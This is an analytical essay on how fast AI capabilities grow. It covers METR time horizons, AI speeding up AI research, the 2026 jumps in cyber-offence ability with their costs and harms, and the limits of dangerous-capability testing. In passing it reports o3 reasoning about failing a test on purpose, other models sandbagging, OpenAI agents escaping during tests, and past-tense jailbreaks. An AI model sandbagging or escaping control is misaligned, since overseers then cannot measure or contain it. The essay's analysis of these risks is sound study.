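METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. Its researchers paid such people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, with bonuses for speed or success. They recorded how long the successful attempts took and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which a model succeeds half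 the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model works. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example used in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's authors.

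The horizon is closely related to the multi-step formula. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps. We would therefore expect the horizon to double at regular intervals if the error rate halves at regular intervals.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a discussion forum article written after METR updated its method, put it at about 3.5 months for recent models. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. These estimates are based on few models, so one strong or weak release can change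 them noticeably.

A doubling time tells us how long it would take to get from one level to another:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(new length ÷ old length)

Going from a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes to one of 40 hours, a working week, takes just over three doublings, or about 21 months at the original rate and 11 months at the faster one. If a legislature took two years to pass a law, the horizon would become about 11 times longer in that time if the original rate continued, or more than 100 times longer if the faster one did.

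The same arithmetic shows how quickly models could go from usually failing at a task to usually succeeding. If every hour of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model with time horizon *H* completes a task of length *L* with probability 2^(−*L*/*H*). It would complete a 40-hour task 20% of the time with a 17-hour horizon, and 80% of the time with a 124-hour horizon. The horizon would grow that much in about 10 months at the faster rate and 20 months at the original one. OpenAI's figures suggest that success rates fall more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, so the real change would probably take longer.

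It is less clear how well these numbers measure danger. METR's original tasks were mostly in software, where a computer can often check the answer, and a model with a long horizon there might be much worse at laboratory work. The human testers also stopped after eight hours, so there is little direct evidence of how long people need for the tasks that would challenge newer models. A program that passes its tests may still be poor. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment from March 2026 in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests.

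The measure is also unreliable for predicting when AI could replace programmers entirely. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that relying on it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, and forecasters disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. An even chance of success is also the wrong standard for some dangers. An attacker who can try again may need a much lower success rate, and a company that wants to leave an AI in charge of something important needs a far higher one.

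By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) had reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Rapid improvement that is hard to measure is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for alarming measurements before regulating.

### Gains after training

A model can also improve after its expensive initial training. One way is through better prompts and tools, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed in 2023. Another is to let the model use more computing power for each answer, which is how OpenAI built its reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. Jared Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o1 show that someone who watched only the loss would have missed this improvement.

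More time to reason lets a model check its work and correct mistakes. In the 20-step example, one chance to correct each mistake raised the chance of success by 43 percentage points. Even a change in settings can help, without a new model. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on the test ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could continue working.

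Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index, and the best score on it began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Reasoning models appeared at roughly the same time, and companies were relying more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI looked at four measures of progress and found a speed-up in all but one, which came from a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the size of the improvement depends on how much freedom a tester gives the model, and an attacker may give it more freedom than a tester does.

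### AI that speeds up AI research

The calculations so far use a constant rate of progress. But the rate will rise if AI becomes good enough to do a large part of AI research. A better model would then help build the next one sooner, and that one would help even more.

OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at parts of this work. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate doubled from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), reporting these figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that humans are still central to AI development.

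AI can complete research tasks without speeding up research, because the remaining work may still limit the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore looked at the pace of progress. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

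The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

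The result still changed some forecasts a great deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

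Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. One method assumed that progress would continue at its recent rate, with no further speed-up, and gave a date before the end of 2027. Another extrapolated from researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and gave mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because METR's assessment influenced the forecast more than anything else did. They also wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors. Their forecasting model had given so little chance to what METR found that it needs repair, and they had not yet worked out why it was wrong.

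### Whether the speed-up will continue

Tom Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI has to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first stage. The second is less certain, because researchers need both ideas and the computing power to run experiments. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so a shortage of computing power is not yet an absolute limit. But it could still stop progress from accelerating beyond several times today's pace. Davidson is unsure whether the loop will become strong enough to keep accelerating, and is less convinced than Lifland and colleagues that it will.

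A simpler possible explanation for Anthropic's faster progress is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, when they began large-scale training in reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's earlier speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to have caused it. On this view, Anthropic's faster progress need not lead to a further acceleration.

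Data on unreleased models are some evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could show one step up, at Claude Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that this explanation no longer fits when METR's data on Anthropic's internal models are added to the graph. The added data do not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because it also predicts a lasting change in the rate.

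OpenAI's pre-training data raise the same problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The sudden change is striking because loss was the predictable part of Ganguli and colleagues' account. But their smooth curves show how loss falls as developers add resources, not how quickly developers will add them or find better methods.

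In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem and caught up by applying two years of human research at once. The bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of work. This explanation doesn't assume that AI helped with the research, and gw thinks any alternative must be shown to be better than it.

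Broader measures of ability do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. A model could then predict text much better without improving as much on difficult tasks. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much faster AI as a whole is improving.

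The cause of the speed-up matters less in the next year or two than it does later. In the earlier example, a single doubling of the pace cut three years of warning to 18 months. If the pace then kept doubling every year, the warning would be about 12 months. In both cases, a safeguard that takes six months to build would be ready in time, but one that takes two years would not.

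## Cybersecurity in 2026: how large the jump was and what harm followed

Cybersecurity is the best field for checking these calculations against real events, because in 2026 outsiders could measure both how fast models improved at hacking and some of the damage that followed. The best-known figures come from Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and its April successor, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181.

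Both models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the test measured only whether they could exploit a flaw. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained partial control of the program without completing an exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, the same general improvements that gave the model this skill also made it better at repairing software. A company that wants a model to fix programs well may therefore get one that can also attack them.

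In a second test, each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from one (a simple crash) to five (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 got past the second level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level ten times on fully updated programs. It succeeded in only about one in 700 attempts, but a single success may be enough for an attacker.

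The model also greatly helped people without security skills. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one night for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

### How far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was

Anthropic was testing its own product, and some critics thought it was exaggerating. Epoch AI checked the claim against all the public evidence it could find (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and drew a trend line through the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

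Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap between GPT-5.5 and the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners. But some of the critics had good reason to think the two models were equally capable. Several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the first comparisons relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

Someone who extended Epoch AI's trend line would have expected a model this good in about November 2026, but it came in April, seven months early. Whether that is sudden depends on how long it takes to respond. A company that needed six months to build a safeguard, and planned to have it ready for November, would have started work in May, a month after the model appeared. A legislature that needs two years would have had to start in November 2024 even if progress had stayed on trend. The trend line only begins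 in early 2025, so no legislature could have used it to decide when to start.

The change looks far more abrupt in the Firefox test because the test gives no credit for a nearly finished exploit. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, built a test that shows both the gradual and the sudden change. The test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

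A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed three of ten attacks on a second network that no model had beaten before. This improvement came without a new model release that would have alerted the public.

The AI Security Institute also estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, using a success rate of 80% where METR uses 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate, seven months of ordinary progress would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did better than either trend predicted. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

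These networks were easier to attack than most real ones because the models started with access, nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

### Was it also better at finding flaws?

An attacker needs to find a flaw before using it, and the size of the jump in finding flaws is much less clear. Anthropic's partners did find a lot of them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla thought the model was as good as an elite security researcher. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models had done a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks.

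But spending rose at the same time. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million worth of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws given as many searches. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

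Curl is only one program, and finding anything new in it is unusually hard. Still, the result supports Epoch AI's view that models were already very good at finding flaws before April. Models probably improved more at judging which flaws were real and serious than at finding them, and this matters because people have to check every report. When security contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports for Anthropic, they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

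### Why Anthropic restricted the model

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. Anyone with the model could presumably have found many of them again. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers could gain the advantage in the short run if AI companies released such models carelessly. Project Glasswing was meant to give the people who maintain important software a head start.

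The head start is weakened because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model recent fixes for Windows and Firefox. The model produced eight different exploits from 21 Windows flaws, each in under six hours and for about $2,000. This kind of work used to take weeks. Companies often have to test an update and shut systems down before they can install it. Finding and fixing more flaws therefore makes software safer for people who update quickly, but temporarily more dangerous for those who don't.

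Attackers were already quick to exploit newly disclosed flaws. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026), so if attackers are going to exploit a flaw, most users have only days to install a fix.

### How soon others caught up

Anthropic could restrict its own model but not its competitors'. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, working with the British institute, reported that four publicly available closed models had finished it by late July (CAISI, 2026). These models' developers could still block dangerous requests, but the safeguards were switched off for the tests.

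Open-weight models took longer:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Open weights | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | No | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | April | No | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | April | No | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | No | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Yes | 1 of 10 |

In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The closed models used for that estimate were from before the April jump. Kimi K3's test results suggested that the jump might have widened the gap again. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced no complete exploits for 41 known browser flaws,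 while the best closed models averaged 20.

If the gap did widen, it soon closed. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so nobody can now withdraw it. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one simulated network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks.

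A model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview became available for anyone to download about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and this one arrived about five months after that forecast. The forecast was fairly accurate, but it was made after the jump in ability, which had come early.

By then the best closed models had improved further. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that its builders spent five months designing, building and securing, without planting any way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of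 its attempts. The institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

### What an attack costs

Lower prices also put these skills within reach of more people. The median cost of taking over Zero Energy was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $168 attack would cost about $13 after a year. The estimate covers AI tests in general, so hacking could get cheaper at a different rate.

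Open-weight models can be far cheaper than closed models, even at equal ability. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on cybersecurity tasks that both always solved. The difference was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, at $6.12.

The cost given for a successful attack can leave out the cost of failed attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and they cost as much as successful ones, then at a success rate of three in ten the total cost per success is about $140. Anthropic makes a similar point about a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD. The search that found it cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand searches that together cost almost $20,000.

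These low prices increase the risk most for small organisations. A thief who hopes to steal millions already finds it worthwhile to hire human experts, but a school or local clinic may have been safe from skilled attackers mainly because it had too little to steal.

### Flaws, fixes and attacks up to December

By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software flaws for 2026. A separate count by CVE.ICU found 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI is behind most of what it is seeing. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounts for little of the rise, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding only 442 of the year's flaws. Many other researchers and companies were also using AI to search code. The tracking website Zero Day Clock warns that the total has also grown because more organisations can now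 file flaw records.

Attackers still use only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but the total has doubled, so the number in use has also doubled, from about 670 to 1,400. The American government's catalogue of exploited flaws, which is more selective, had added 324 flaws in 2026 by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 that KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) gives for 2025. These counts don't measure the number of victims, since attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands.

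Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list. The list showed 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers. At the average rate since April, about 31 fixes a month, fixing those would take 13 years. The real time should be much shorter, because the list may be out of date and AI can help write fixes. But a model can find flaws in thousands of projects at once, and each project needs somebody to check the flaws, repair the code and release it.

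For months, officials saw the discoveries but not the attacks they had feared. In September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI would favour attackers at first because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still the case on 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

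Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes how attackers ran software that security teams use to test their own defences with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such tool in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI warned that criminals and groups working for states were using the tool.

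AI made these attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough, but they were not using it to write exploits that only a few experts could have written before. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI could find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. A forgotten key is one organisation's mistake, so it does not appear in a public list of software flaws. The share of recorded flaws that attackers use could therefore stay at 1.4% while such attacks multiply.

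Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during security tests, with no criminals involved. They usually used simple methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped, which led the company to pause training.

### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest loss of the year and the hardest to attribute to AI. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that, according to Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

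The AI tool used in the Binance hack belonged to Binance itself. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the hackers could have done everything else without AI. On this account, the danger came from giving an AI system access to valuable things and letting an outsider take control of it. Restricting models that write exploits would not have helped, because a weak model with enough access could be just as useful to a thief.

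Segal's argument covers only the known steps, and the hackers may have used AI in ways that left no trace. But nobody could download a model of Mythos Preview's class until November, after the theft. Counting the $6.3 billion as damage from the April jump would be a mistake, and so would treating the theft as unrelated to AI.

### Restriction, defence or slow adoption

The disaster that some people feared in April had not happened by early December. Anthropic's restriction is one possible reason. Developers controlled access to the models best at writing exploits until November, and the attacks the NCSC described did not require such a model. Critics of Anthropic's caution pointed out that GPT-5.5 was publicly available for most of that time without causing a disaster. But GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at writing exploits and had its own safeguards, which weakens their comparison. The illegal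 resellers are a reason to doubt that such controls keep every criminal out.

Better defence probably helped too, especially in the browsers and operating systems that Glasswing's partners maintain. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers, received fixes for more than 1,000 flaws in October alone. The benefit is hard to measure because an attack prevented by a fix leaves no record. But fixing new flaws doesn't protect an organisation that has left a password exposed, which was the kind of weakness attackers were using.

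Attackers' slow adoption of AI fits the quiet summer best. Old weaknesses were plentiful, so most criminals had little need for a better way in. Many people who tried to write exploits with AI also did it badly. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, describes how VulnCheck's researchers reviewed over 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August. They often found AI-written fakes, and the commonest reason for rejecting a collection was that it contained no exploit code at all. (Skilled attackers don't usually publish their work, so this says more about amateurs than about states.)

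The delay lasted only months, though, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary businesses to need decades. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at individual cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.6 had been in February, and attacks began to rise in September. The NCSC did not say which models the attackers used, so the timing only suggests that GLM-5.2 contributed. If it did, attackers put this ability to use about three months after it became cheap and downloadable, and about seven months after it first appeared in the best closed models.

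If so, the April jump may not have caused much of its harm yet. Models as good as Mythos 5 became downloadable only in November, and the attacks reported so far seem more likely to have involved older or weaker ones. Few attacks in 2027 would suggest that defence and attackers' habits matter more than restricting access to models, while a sharp rise would suggest that the restrictions had been preventing attacks.

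GPT-6 Astra, which also took over Zero Energy, was in use by September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight model as capable as Astra could appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC likewise expects open-weight models to reach the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Defenders have been told roughly how long they have to prepare, but most of the flaws on Anthropic's list are still unfixed.

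## Whether tests can show the danger in time

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a network built for the test, but they have no such direct test for biological weapons. National laws and weapons treaties forbid some of the experiments such a test would require, and publishing the results could help an attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. They then have to judge how much the model would help with a weapon.

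### How testers look for a dangerous ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a description of a possible attack, including who would carry it out, which skills they lack and which steps would probably stop them. Testers choose tasks that resemble the hardest steps, and they often switch off the model's safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They compare the model's results with those of experts, or compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet. The company then decides whether the scores put the model close to a threshold.

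Anthropic ran about ten kinds of test on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The simplest measured what the model knew about biological weapons. Others checked whether it could get around DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and how much it helped people with the steps needed to acquire a weapon. Scale AI ran a longer comparison in which non-experts worked on ten biology problems, either with AI or with only an internet search. The most complex problems took up to 13 hours.

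Such tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model guides a novice through a task as hard as making a weapon, it has the ability. If it fails, testers know only that it failed with those prompts, tools and people. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never completed the attack on the simulated network The Last Ones in ten attempts. If a model's true chance of success is *p*, then

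chance of ten failures in a row = (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that succeeds on 26% of its attempts at a task still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. Ten straight failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. To rule out success rates above 3% by the same 5% standard, testers would need to see about 100 failures in a row.

A high score can be just as hard to interpret. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* gives the example of models that score in the top 1% of entrants to the Biology Olympiad. Some people concluded that AI could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu, and others replied that the models were only repeating facts. The essay suggests a much harder test, perhaps lasting three months, with a large payment for anyone who succeeds. If people without AI also did well, that would be bad news, but safeguards on models would probably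 not be the way to reduce the risk.

Since 2025 the best models have mostly passed the easy tests but not the very hard ones. They know more than many specialists, but there is no public proof that they can get a novice through the whole job.

### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

Testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used better scaffolding to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards that refuse risky biology tasks.

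Strong models can also saturate a test, scoring so high that it no longer measures how capable they are, as happened in cybersecurity in 2026. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's system card, Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's tests. The company now relies less on pass marks and more on an overall assessment of risk, which is reasonable but makes the conclusion depend on a few people's judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about biological and chemical weapons but objected that it relied too heavily on subjective work by a small number of experts. It also objected that poor elicitation of the model's abilities may have affected one of the automated tests.

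Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In one experiment, researchers told OpenAI's o3 that a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge might lead them to remove some of its abilities. In its written reasoning, the model considered failing on purpose so that the company would release it. Other models have scored lower than usual after similar warnings, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Because the researchers had told the models what was at stake, these experiments show that a model can hide an ability, but not how often models do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

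### How far below the danger the alarm must be

Even an accurate result goes out of date before the next test. A safety margin therefore has to cover the time between tests as well as the time needed to build the safeguard. If ability doubles at regular intervals, then

alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(months of delay ÷ doubling time)

where the delay is the months between tests plus the months needed to build the safeguard.

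Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every 3.5 months, the faster of METR's estimates. A company tests its best model every six months and starts adding a safeguard, which takes three months, if the model reaches a set threshold. In the worst case, the model falls just short of the threshold in one test, so the company doesn't start on the safeguard until the next test and finishes it nine months after the first. The task length grows about sixfold in that time, so the company has to set the threshold at 6.7 hours to have the safeguard ready before the model becomes dangerous.

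| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to build safeguard | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 3 months | 16.4 hours |
| 3.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6.7 hours |
| 3.5 months | 1 month | 3 months | 18.1 hours |
| 3.5 months | 6 months | 12 months | 1.1 hours |

Monthly tests let the company raise the alarm level from 6.7 to 18.1 hours, so fewer harmless models would set off the alarm. If the safeguard takes a year, the alarm level has to be about one hour. Models passed that level in 2025, so the company should already have started work on the safeguard.

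The formula also assumes steady progress. If a model arrived seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did in cybersecurity, the alarm would have to be set at 1.7 hours instead of 6.7. Biology has no single scale like this, so companies choose their margins largely by judgement.

A wide margin is inconvenient for people with good reasons to use the model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that Claude Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. The company had set the safeguards this wide because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

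*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recommends setting several warning levels. With only one final threshold, a company can treat any ability the model still lacks as a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it. With earlier warning levels, the company would commit in advance to which results trigger stricter measures, and would have to explain any decision not to take them.

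### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model does in tests before release and how useful or risky it proves in the real world. One of several causes it gives is that many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut.

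Models with similar scores can also behave very differently in use. When researchers fine-tuned some models to sound warm and sympathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their test scores hardly changed. Testers also cannot foresee everything users will try. For example, people have got past safeguards by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

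The gap can make a model look safer than it is, or more dangerous. Biology has examples of both.

### From "beyond the models" to "cannot rule it out"

The first studies of AI and biological weapons were reassuring. RAND (2024) asked teams of people to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. Experts scored the plans, and RAND concluded that this task was beyond the models of summer 2023. At about the same time, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 biologists and students and found gains too small to be statistically significant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such early studies were small, may have used people unlike real attackers, and soon became outdated.

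By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its AI would give people serious help with weapons. In its trials, people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. This result led the company to add its stricter safeguards.

OpenAI had warned in April that its models were approaching its "high" level of biological risk. That summer it treated ChatGPT Agent and then GPT-5 Thinking as having reached that level. Like Anthropic, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the threshold had been crossed. In about 18 months, the leading companies had gone from finding little sign of danger to being unable to show that their models were safe.

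Anthropic now uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give significant help with known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team design and use a new weapon without the very rare expertise this would otherwise require.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out serious help with weapons |
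| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably at CB-1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | At CB-1, below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | At CB-1, below CB-2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 |

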